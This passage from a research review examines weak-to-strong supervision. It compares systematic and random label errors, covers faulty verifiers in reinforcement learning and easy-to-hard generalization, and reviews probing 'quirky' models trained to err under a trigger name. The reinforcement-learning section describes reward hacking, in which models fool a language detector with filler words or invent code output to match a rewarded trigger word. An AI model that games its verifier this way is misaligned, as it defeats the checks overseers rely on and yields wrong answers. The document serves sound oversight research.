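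With systematic errors, the student's agreement with its supervisor can rise while its accuracy falls. Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate and, early in training, the student is 82% accurate and shares the supervisor's mistakes on 10% of items. Agreement is 0.7 + 0.82 − 1 + 0.2 = 72%. Later, the student's accuracy falls to 76%, but it shares the supervisor's mistakes on 22% of items, so agreement rises to 90%. An experimenter who relied on agreement would keep the less accurate student. Uniform noise can therefore make a method look better for two reasons, because the student learns fewer errors and the experimenter can tell when to stop training.

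Under uniform noise, a perfect student would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor on about 70% of new items. Burns and colleagues found that after plain finetuning, students' agreement with small models was often noticeably higher than the small models' accuracy. They take this as evidence that students copy errors. Copying is probably part of the explanation, but two models can also make the same mistake independently because an item is hard or ambiguous. A fairer measure of copying would compare how often the student and the ceiling model, which learned from correct labels, make the same mistakes as the supervisor.

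Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This is encouraging for small-model supervision, but human errors may be easier to imitate.

The researchers also added random noise to a small model's labels to make them harder to imitate. The students imitated the small model less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end.

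A further test suggests that a student can learn its supervisor's errors and still keep the knowledge needed to correct them. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's features. The same kind of probe reached 78% when the researchers first finetuned the model on a small model's labels. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's features. The experiment used only small-model errors, so the correct answers might be harder to read after training on errors that are easier to learn.

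### Random and structured errors in medical images

In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) later compared random flips with a model's own errors in a related setting. They had BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical pictures and their captions, label three collections of medical images. They trained small image classifiers on these labels together with some correct ones, then repeated the training with randomly corrupted labels at the same nominal error rate.

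The table gives the classifiers' AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For images with several possible findings, the table gives the average AUC across findings.

| Images | Number of correct labels | Correct labels only | With BiomedCLIP's labels added | With randomly corrupted labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
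| Lymph-node tissue | 10 | 0.579 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions | 100 | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Skin lesions | 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | 0.539 | 0.619 | 0.575 |
| Chest X-rays | 1,000 | 0.673 | 0.627 | 0.600 |

The tissue images allow the cleanest comparison, because the only task is to decide whether the tissue contains cancer, and the two answers are equally common. BiomedCLIP mislabels 27.2% of the images and has an AUC of about 0.84. Classifiers trained on 50,000 of its labels performed about as well as BiomedCLIP itself, while those trained on randomly corrupted labels did far better. When 1,000 correct labels were already available, adding the randomly corrupted labels improved the classifier, but adding BiomedCLIP's labels made it considerably worse.

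The student in this experiment was smaller than the model that labeled its data, unlike in a usual weak-to-strong experiment. BiomedCLIP has 400 million parameters, while the main student had 8 million and was pretrained on ordinary photographs. A student with so little relevant knowledge may be more likely than a large language model to reproduce systematic errors in its labels. When Xu and colleagues trained six student networks with up to 89 million parameters on mostly BiomedCLIP labels, the AUC stayed between 0.841 and 0.865. Using a larger student therefore helped little, although even the largest was small compared with those in the language experiments.

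The gap on skin lesions is harder to interpret. There are eight possible diagnoses, but BiomedCLIP classified lesions only as malignant or benign, and the researchers applied that classification across all eight. Random corruption, by contrast, left most of the information about the specific diagnosis intact. It is also unclear whether the error rates were matched, because about 35% of BiomedCLIP's classifications were wrong, while the stated error rate for the comparison was 20.5%.

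On chest X-rays, random label errors did more damage than BiomedCLIP's errors. Each image has 15 yes-or-no labels, and most of the findings are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a certain disease. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 14 of those images labeled positive, but it also gives a positive label to about 277 images without the disease, so only about 5% of the positive labels are correct. BiomedCLIP judges only crudely whether an X-ray looks abnormal, but that judgment contains some information about nearly every disease. Uniform noise is therefore not always the easier condition, even at the same error rate. Results from balanced yes-or-no tasks may not carry over to rare events such as serious failures of an AI system.

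The X-ray experiment also contains a clear case of reversed labels. One of the 15 labels, "No Finding", means that the image looks normal, but the researchers applied BiomedCLIP's abnormality score to it as well. A student trained on 50,000 of these labels and only 50 correct ones reached an AUC of 0.284 on "No Finding", much worse than guessing. The reversal came from how the researchers assigned the labels, not from the difficulty of the images, but the student still learned it.

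### Experiments with human supervisors

A limited search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no weak-to-strong experiment in which labels are more likely to be wrong on items that people find harder. It also found no replication of the six-way comparison and no published result from the third-grader test that Burns and colleagues suggested.

The closest experiment used people who were short of time. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) paid online workers to write answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each. The researchers finetuned the language model Llama 3 70B on these answers. To test ways of improving the model further, they had other workers compare pairs of answers, with 30 seconds to a minute per pair.

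Some of the human answers were plainly wrong. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature instead of the machine-learning method. A model trained on other workers' answers gave a correct explanation, and a worker chose it to replace the wrong one.

Workers preferred a model's answer to the human one, with at least moderate confidence, on more than 20% of questions. Ye and colleagues take this to confirm that a student can surpass human supervisors. It shows that the student did better on some questions, but not that it did better on average, since workers were more confident overall when they chose the human answers. Ye and colleagues scored the finished models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to reference answers, so these scores are not directly comparable with a PGR.

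The researchers had run similar experiments with small models in place of people, which allows a rough comparison. The results with people looked most like the simulated ones in which the written answers were unreliable but the comparisons were reliable. At least on this task, small models seem to have been less reliable than people at comparing answers. But the instructions were within the workers' abilities, and the researchers did not match the error rates of people and models.

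Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not reproduce the mistakes people make on tasks beyond their ability. A rushed worker may give a short or careless answer to an easy question, while someone with plenty of time may still accept a persuasive error in a difficult proof. The experiment shows that a large model can learn something useful from hurried human work, but it provides little evidence about errors that more time would not fix.

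Other recent work changes the supervisor's errors without using people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* trains the supervisor on data that differs significantly from the student's. The supervisor's mistakes then depend partly on which items are unfamiliar to it, and these may not be the ones people find hard.

Chess would be a convenient domain for filling the gap because its puzzles already have human difficulty ratings. The 2023 experiments included both chess and artificial label errors, but the six-way comparison covered only the language tasks.

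## Evidence from noisy-label learning and reinforcement learning

Research in two neighbouring fields compares random and item-dependent errors more directly. Noisy-label researchers have trained the same network on both kinds of error at the same error rate, and reinforcement learning researchers have trained language models with faulty checkers. Neither group set out to study weak supervisors and strong students, so the relevance of each result depends on how closely its set-up resembles a pretrained language model learning from a person.

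### Simulated raters and random flips

Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, used neural networks to simulate human raters. For each image dataset, they trained 10 to 20 networks on about half of the images with correct labels and had them label the other half. They controlled the error rate mainly by varying the training length and settings. They then gave each image the label from one randomly chosen network. For comparison, they flipped correct labels at random at the same overall rate.

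The table shows the test accuracy of a standard image classifier after plain training on each set of labels.

| Task | Wrong labels | Accuracy with simulated raters' errors | Accuracy with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue or not (2 classes) | 10% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| | 18% | 78.9% | 82.2% |
| | 23% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| Cats or dogs (2 classes) | 9% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| | 20% | 85.4% | 88.8% |
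| | 29% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 11% | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| | 19% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| | 48% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 25% | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| | 38% | 51.1% | 34.4% |
| | 43% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

With two classes, the simulated raters' errors were at least as harmful as random flips, and clearly worse in three of the six comparisons, but with 100 classes they were much less harmful. Gu and colleagues suggest that in two-class tasks the raters mislabel ambiguous images, which corrupts the boundary the student has to learn. With many classes, raters mostly confuse similar ones. If a rater mistakes one mammal for another, the label still identifies the picture as a mammal, whereas a random flip may label it a vehicle.

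The two-class results are the better guide to weak-to-strong experiments, because Burns and colleagues turned their language datasets into yes-or-no questions. We can roughly convert the result for cats and dogs into a PGR. In a separate experiment, the same type of network reached 97.8% on this task with correct labels. If that is the ceiling and the supervisor is 80% accurate, the student trained on the raters' labels, which reached 85.4%, has a PGR of (85.4 − 80) / (97.8 − 80), or about 0.30. The PGR with random flips is 0.49, so they would overstate it by about 0.19. At error rates of 9% and 29%, the same calculation gives a difference of less than 0.05. On tumour tissue with 23% wrong labels, the student trained on the raters' labels was slightly less accurate than those labels, while the one trained on random flips was almost five points more accurate than its labels.

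The raters' errors can do less harm than random flips under plain training but more under a method designed for noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with 19% wrong labels, one such method raised accuracy from 72.9% to 86.9% with random flips, but only from 78.4% to 83.4% with the raters' errors. Testing the method only on random flips would therefore overstate its gain on the raters' errors, giving 14 points instead of 5. A likely reason is that many such methods treat items that the network fits poorly as suspect, and Forouzesh and Thiran note that these include hard items with correct labels.

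These students differ from a large language model in their raters and their pretraining. The simulated raters were often as large as the student, and some had the same architecture, which may have made their errors unusually easy to copy. Gu and colleagues also found that students pretrained on many ordinary photographs lost less accuracy as the raters' error rate rose. This held for CIFAR-10 and for cats and dogs, but not for tumour tissue, which looks nothing like those photographs. Pretraining may therefore protect a language model less on unfamiliar material than on familiar material. Gu and colleagues did not test whether pretraining narrows the gap between raters' errors and random flips.

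They also found that label errors reduced accuracy more on tasks that the student could learn well from correct labels. That fits the earlier argument that errors do the most damage on items that are hard for the supervisor but not for the student.

### A student that also has correct labels

*Strength from Weakness* found no sign that a simulated labeller's errors are worse than random ones. In its experiments, a network learned features of CIFAR-10 images from many weak labels, then a classifier was trained on those features with a smaller number, n, of correct labels. Test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^γ, so a larger γ means faster learning.

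Without weak labels, γ was about 0.45. When the number of weak labels grew with the square of n, γ rose to 0.97 with labels from a 90% accurate network and to 0.81 with randomly noisy labels. Ten times as many correct labels would then cut the error by a factor of about 9 with the network's labels and 6.5 with the randomly noisy ones.

This is evidence against a large penalty for item-dependent errors, and it agrees with Gu and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10 at a similar error rate. But it may be weak evidence about yes-or-no tasks, where a wrong label cannot be nearly right. The final step also used correct labels, which let the student discard mistakes it had learned from the weak labels. A student trained only on its supervisor's labels would not get that correction.

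### How closely simulated raters resemble people

Gu and colleagues compared their simulated raters with people on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with about 50 human labels. People were wrong only 4.8% of the time, so the researchers increased the share of human mistakes to match the networks' error rates. For each image, they then calculated how much probability would have to move between labels to turn the simulated distribution into the adjusted human one, and averaged the results.

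At a 13% error rate, the distance from the human labels was 0.207 for random flips, 0.196 for class-dependent flips and 0.180 for the simulated raters. The distance would have been 0.26 if the simulated and human mistakes had fallen on entirely different images. The simulated raters were therefore only about 13% closer to the human labels than random flips were. Part of the remaining distance is sampling error, since each simulated set had only ten labels per image. Even so, a model's errors seem to resemble human errors only slightly more than random flips do.

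Researchers have also collected real mistakes instead of simulating them, as Wei and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. Gu and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues (2020) took another approach, adding wrongly labelled web images to a clean dataset. This changes the images as well as the labels, so it is more relevant to web-collected data than to a person judging a fixed set of items.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to re-label handwritten digits and artificial images made by blending two digits. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones, whose original labels came from a classifier.

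That 33% is not an error rate, because many blended images have no correct answer. The dataset's makers also drew each label at random from the classifier's probabilities, which would produce some disagreement by itself. But on new blended images that people disagreed about, a small network trained on the classifier's labels matched the classifier's labels for those images 88% of the time, while the same kind of network trained on people's majority labels matched them only 57% of the time. A student can evidently learn a model's labelling habits where those habits differ from people's.

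Pavlovic and colleagues also report that their networks fitted the classifier's labels easily but had difficulty reproducing human uncertainty. This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' worry about students imitating human errors, but that worry concerns models trained on a great deal of human writing, and these networks were trained on none.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each question, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may compare the answer with a reference, run a program against tests or use another model to judge it. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

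Random mistakes weaken this signal in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones. A correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the advantage of being correct is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With 20% errors of each kind, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.6. If both error rates equal ρ, J is 1 − 2ρ, the same quantity that determined the effect of noisy labels earlier. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that, in theory and in some experiments, learning is slower when J is positive and stops when J is zero, and the model gets worse when J is negative.

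Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But a model from another family collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4. In other studies, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the training settings.

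### Errors that a model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic verifier errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. Their two language models got about 20% of answers right at the start and about 90% after training with a perfect verifier. When the verifier wrongly rejected or accepted answers at random, at rates of 20% or 50%, training was slower but final accuracy was usually similar.

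When the verifier systematically rejected correct answers, this also mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did much more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50 of 500. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and the model stopped improving. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect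 verifier.

The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but to use the word "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this link by comparing the accuracy of answers containing a trigger with that of other answers to the same question. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if the answers containing them were less accurate, and to a plateau if those answers were more accurate.

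The initial error rate predicted the final results poorly. When the researchers halved the range of acceptable answers and placed it entirely on one side of the correct value, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the final results were worse, especially for one of the models. The researchers suggest that the models learned to overestimate or underestimate because the range was one-sided.

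### Why a verifier is different from a fixed set of labels

The share of wrong labels stays the same throughout training in a weak-to-strong experiment, but in reinforcement learning the model can change the error rate because it writes the answers that the verifier scores. Suppose an honest attempt is correct 20% of the time, and a trick that appears in 1% of answers is always rewarded. The verifier's error rate is only about 1%, but the trick is rewarded five times as often as an honest attempt. Training therefore makes the trick more common, which raises the error rate.

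In reinforcement learning, an error in the reward also has no effect unless the model produces an answer that exploits it. A student that learns from fixed labels is trained on every wrong label, whether or not it would have given that answer itself. Wrongful rejections also do less harm in reinforcement learning if the model can reach the same correct answer in an acceptable form, which is impossible when the items and labels are fixed.

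Finally, a successful trick can spread to every question. The "python" trick ruined answers to nearly all questions, while the reversed supervisor in the earlier example made its student fail only on the hard items.

The collapses are therefore not evidence that standard weak-to-strong experiments overstate success, because a student can't exploit fixed labels in this way. They become relevant if developers use a weakly supervised student as a reward model and train another model against it. People's tendency to accept persuasive wrong answers is dangerous there, because a model can learn to be persuasive.

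### Wrong reference answers

Errors that a model cannot trigger at will are closer to fixed wrong labels, and they seem to behave much more like noise. For example, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang (2026) in which incomplete software tests accepted some incorrect programs. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2, and the errors did not become more common over 800 training steps.

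Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a dataset of maths problems with supposedly wrong reference answers. An earlier team had built it from problems that a seven-billion-parameter model had apparently got wrong, using the model's answers as the references, and had reported surprisingly good results with it. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of these references were actually correct, and removed them.

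With 10% of the references wrong, average accuracy on the maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with correct references. With all of them wrong, it was 9.8 points lower. The model did about as well as with entirely wrong references, or better, when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The 9.8 points were therefore roughly the whole benefit of correct references. A 10% error rate removed about 15% of that benefit, slightly more than a proportional loss.

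The model earned much higher rewards from the wrong references than from correct ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model's existing errors and the model explores fewer alternatives. After training only on wrong references, the model solved fewer problems than the original model when both had several attempts at each problem.

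Replacing every reference with a random number did even more harm, lowering accuracy to 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the original model. A random number almost never matches the model's answer, so correct answers and ordinary mistakes both get no reward. At a 10% error rate, random references would probably do little harm, because the model learns nothing from questions on which every answer gets zero reward. Randomly flipping rewards is quite different because it regularly rewards wrong answers.

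A rough comparison across studies also suggests that the model's own mistakes are not much worse than random flips. On the same benchmark, Lv and colleagues' model lost about four points when 40% of rewards were flipped, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over three when half of the references were wrong. But the models and training methods differed, and accuracy on this benchmark may not depend much on the quality of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that, for the model Zhu and Kang used, purely random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark's problems during pretraining. Zhu and Kang also tested the model on newer problems, which reduces this concern.

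The wrong references also differ from a human supervisor's labels because they repeat the student's own mistakes, whereas a weaker supervisor may make mistakes that the student would not. The experiment used only problems that the model had got wrong, so it can't compare errors on hard items with errors on easy ones.

### Human mistakes and hard problems

Zhu and Kang also tested how training on human errors affects large language models. Their experiment is the closest in either field to a strong model learning from flawed human supervision. They took 600 examples from a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, found mistakes in 372 of them and corrected these by hand. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate on a separately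 corrected test when trained on the original version.

This shows that strong pretrained models do not automatically correct for human mistakes. Without a comparison set containing the same number of random errors, though, we can't conclude that human mistakes are worse than random ones. Zhu and Kang attribute many of the mistakes to ambiguous questions and complex data, but they did not measure whether harder questions had more mistakes.

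There is direct evidence that when language models act as verifiers, their errors depend on problem difficulty. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Variation in Verification* (2026) measured how well language models judge answers without a reference. The verifiers rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

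These two results come from different comparisons, but a verifier with both weaknesses on the same hard problems would accept 83% of wrong answers and only 51% of correct ones. J would be −0.32 on those problems, so training would favour wrong answers to them even if J were well above zero on average. Common training methods compare only answers to the same question, so reliable rewards on easy questions would not correct the ranking on hard ones. An experimenter who spread the same number of errors evenly over all problems could keep J positive everywhere and would miss this failure. But *Variation in Verification* measured verdicts on fixed sets of answers and did not train a model on them.

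## Training only on items the supervisor can judge

If a supervisor's mistakes fall mainly on hard items, an experimenter can train the student only on easy ones and hope that what it learns carries over to the hard ones. Researchers call this carryover easy-to-hard generalization. The training set then contains few wrong labels, but it has no labels for the hard items, which matter most.

Whether leaving out the hard items helps depends on how the supervisor labels them and how well the student generalizes from easy items. In the earlier example, 30% of items are hard and each supervisor is 75% accurate overall. A student trained on all of the coin-flip supervisor's labels gets half of the hard items right, so training only on easy items helps only if the student gets more than half of them right. A student trained on all of the reversed supervisor's labels gets every hard item wrong, so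 leaving those items out cannot make it worse. If a student trained only on easy items gets all the easy items and 80% of the hard ones right, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% = 94%. That is a PGR of 0.76 with either supervisor, compared with 0.4 for training on all of the coin-flip supervisor's labels and −0.2 for training on all of the reversed supervisor's labels.

### Easy chess puzzles and easy questions

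Burns and colleagues tested this approach with correct labels, so any shortfall had to come from the choice of training items. In chess, they finetuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300. They compared each finetuned model with its zero-shot baseline, the same model before finetuning.

On the test set as a whole, the finetuned models beat the baseline, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated 800 or less. The benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on those rated 2000 or more, the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse. Rating gaps this wide are very large for human players. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1200 would solve only about 1% of puzzles rated 2000.

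The baseline was also strong, because the pretraining data included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher. The models may already have had some ability to find difficult moves, and training on easy puzzles may have shifted them toward simple ones instead.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used their measure of difficulty based on model size. They trained students on items up to a given difficulty, with the same number of items at each cutoff, and tested them on items of all difficulties. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder training items, so training only on easy items lowered accuracy even without label errors. Large students trained on easy items still often did well. Since the test included many easy items, accuracy probably fell more on hard items than it did overall.

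Results looked better in a preliminary test that used GPT-4's difficulty ratings, where students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of items generalized very well. Burns and colleagues caution that noise in the ratings may have helped. If GPT-4 rated some hard questions as easy, the "easy" training set would have included them.

### Easy data against noisily labelled hard data

Hase and colleagues reported much more encouraging results, using a score similar to the PGR:

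supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test items. The first is measured after the model trains on easy items, the second after it trains on hard items, and the third before any training. The baseline is therefore the untrained student's accuracy, whereas the PGR uses the supervisor's.

With the language model Llama 2 70B, easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. The tests covered school science, college-level science and maths, general-knowledge trivia and grade-school maths. Training used only eight or ten examples in the prompt, or 160 items for finetuning or a linear probe. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, which is similar to how Burns and colleagues describe elicitation.

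They also compared training on easy data with training on noisily labelled hard data, the choice an experimenter faces when the supervisor struggles with hard items. They trained linear probes on either high-school or college questions and tested them on college questions. The college labels always had twice the error rate of the high-school labels. Training on high-school questions gave better results once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong.

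The break-even point could be quite different with a human supervisor. The supervisor in the earlier example with a floor of 0.5 was wrong on 6% of easy items and 44% of hard ones, a ratio much larger than two to one. Hase and colleagues set only an error rate for each level, so the errors within a level were presumably random. If people's mistakes on hard questions follow a pattern that the student can learn, easy data would probably become the better choice at a lower error rate.

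A larger training set could favour the hard data if the errors in that data are random. By the 1/(2p − 1)² rule for yes-or-no items, 160 labels with 20% random errors carry about as much information as 58 correct ones, and 160 with 10% errors carry about as much as 102. Losing the same share of information matters much less with 100,000 labels than with 160.

Hase and colleagues found that easy training data became less useful as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, training on eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%. They could test only questions that people had labelled reliably, and they could not rule out that the models had seen some of them during pretraining.

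### Learning to judge solutions

Easy items may be more useful for teaching a model to judge answers than to write them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on competition maths problems, treating official difficulty levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. They used labelled solutions to easy problems to train a reward model to score each step of a solution, then used it to score solutions to hard problems.

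Weighting a vote among many solutions by the reward model's scores made it more accurate than a simple majority vote, especially on hard problems. Using the reward model for reinforcement learning helped less with hard problems. A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 28.8% to 34.0% overall, slightly above an earlier model trained on all difficulty levels. Its accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones, a gain of about three problems out of about 260.

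Adding hard problems to ordinary finetuning did not help with hard problems either, at least for this student, which failed most of them either way. A model finetuned on solutions at all five levels solved 13.7% of the hard problems, compared with 14.9% for the one finetuned on levels 1 to 3.

Sun and colleagues got a similar result in programming. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a reward model on introductory problems, then had the reward model choose the best of 16 programs for each test problem. On interview problems, the chosen programs passed 25.8% of the tests on average, compared with 19.9% for a single program from a model trained on all levels. On the harder competition problems, the chosen programs passed 10.0%, compared with 11.3%.

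### Flawed solutions to hard problems against correct subtasks

Another option is to break a hard problem into parts that the supervisor can handle. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) compared this with flawed supervision on the whole problem. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to split about 42,000 hard maths problems into about 67,000 subtasks. They then replaced a chosen share of the correct solutions with ones that had wrong final answers, and finetuned Llama 3 8B on solutions to either the problems or the subtasks.

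Training on hard problems worked much better than training on subtasks. On the MATH benchmark, a student trained on solutions to whole problems scored about 11 points higher than one trained on subtask solutions, even though 90% of the whole-problem solutions were wrong, compared with only 10% of the subtask solutions. On several tests, students trained on the mostly wrong solutions even outscored those trained on entirely correct subtask solutions.

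This evidence for keeping the hard items is weaker than it looks, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly right. He et al. checked samples of wrong solutions by hand and found errors in only 11.7% of the steps in GPT-4o-mini's. If 90% of solutions are wrong and 11.7% of their steps are bad, only about 11% of the steps in the training data are bad. A yes-or-no label has no correct steps to learn from, so if 90% of such labels were wrong, the student would learn the opposite answer.

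The advantage shrank or disappeared when the wrong solutions had more bad steps. Command-R-2024-08 gave a wrong final answer 87.7% of the time, and 40% of the steps in its wrong solutions were bad. Its student scored 32.8% on MATH, compared with 44.8% for a student trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions with a 90% error rate. For an older version, Command-R-2024-03, 62.6% of the steps in wrong solutions were bad, and its student did worse on four of five tests than one trained on subtasks. The supervisors may also have differed in style or clarity, so bad steps may not explain the whole difference. Still, the rate of wrong final answers is a poor guide to whether hard problems are worth keeping.

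GPT-4o-mini derived the subtasks from correct solutions to the full problems. A real supervisor who cannot solve a problem would have to split it up without knowing the solution, and might choose the wrong parts or miss the step that makes the problem hard.

He and colleagues also trained on both. Adding subtask solutions with a 10% error rate to hard solutions with a 50% error rate raised average accuracy on the five tests from 35.4% to 36.0%. Training for twice as long on the hard solutions alone lowered it to 33.0%. The gain is small, but a supervisor who can give partly correct solutions to hard problems may not have to choose between hard problems and subtasks.

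### Why the findings conflict

Kordi and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have overestimated how well training carries over between levels of difficulty. They divided questions into ten bands of difficulty, estimated from other models' answers, then finetuned seven models on one band at a time and tested each model on the other nine. The gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance. In distant bands, the finetuned model was sometimes worse than the zero-shot baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, training on the easiest band helped with other easy questions, but performance fell quickly in the harder half.

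| Study | Measure of difficulty | Training and test items | Training | Result on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Ratings from human players | Rated up to 800–1300; tested at 2000 or more | Finetuning, mostly on 50,000 puzzles | No better than zero-shot |
| Hase and colleagues | Six human measures and one based on models | For example, high school; tested on college | A few examples or up to 160 items | 70–100% of the gap recovered |
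| Sun and colleagues, maths | Official competition levels | Levels 1–3; tested on 4–5 | Finetuning on written solutions | About the same as training on all levels |
| Kordi and colleagues | Fitted from models' answers | One tenth of items; tested on the other tenths | Finetuning of all the model's parameters | Gains fade with distance and can turn negative |

Kordi and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the measure of difficulty. Human measures match model difficulty poorly, so a training set that people consider easy may contain many items that are hard for a model. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with a model-based measure, and the chess models failed on hard puzzles although the ratings came from people.

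The size of the difficulty gap between training and test items fits the results better. Training carried over well between neighbouring difficulty bands and from high school to college, less well from third grade to college, and not at all from easy chess puzzles to those rated 2000 or more. When the measure of difficulty is only loosely related to what is hard for the student, the easy and hard sets overlap in how hard they are for it, so the real gap is smaller than it appears.

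With a human supervisor, however, the relevant split is by whether people can label an item. If the items that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models, the items people can label will include some that are hard for the student. This approach would then be easier for the student than Kordi and colleagues' experiment, in which the training items were all at one level of model difficulty.

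Their choice of baseline also makes the results look less favourable to easy data. Their models had already learned to follow instructions, so the zero-shot baseline included much of what a few easy examples might otherwise bring out. On ARC, the school science questions that Hase and colleagues also used, training on any band, easy or hard, made almost no difference on any other band. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that easy and hard examples worked equally well on ARC.

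Student size explains little of the conflict. Kordi and colleagues saw broadly the same pattern in models from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues recovered nearly all the gap between high-school and college questions with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The training method may matter more. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tests Qwen language models trained only on simpler planning problems. Every training method except plain supervised finetuning improved their results on harder problems, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. Plain finetuning also failed in chess and in Kordi and colleagues' experiments. However, no one has varied the measure, the gap and the method in a single experiment, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

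Experimenters who leave out hard items should probably still keep everything the supervisor labels reliably, including items of medium difficulty. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students learned maths from a stronger model's feedback on their own answers. Students trained only on very easy or only on very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a broad mix. Shin and colleagues' theory also supports keeping medium items, because the very easiest items may contain none of the hard patterns the student needs to learn.

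### Probes trained on easy items

Easy items can also help to recover correct answers from a model that has learned to give wrong ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal features, using only "Alice" prompts from the easiest quarter of items, and tested the probes on "Bob" prompts from the hardest quarter.

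The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, compared with 89% when it was also trained on harder items. Mallen and colleagues calculated these percentages, a version of the PGR, from AUC instead of accuracy. The results varied a good deal between datasets, and the same type of probe recovered only 40% on the science questions in SciQ.

This is encouraging for the imitation problem, because a model can evidently repeat a learned mistake and still represent the correct answer internally. But finetuning also taught these models the correct answers in the "Alice" prompts. A model that learned only from a mistaken supervisor might represent the correct answers to hard questions less clearly.

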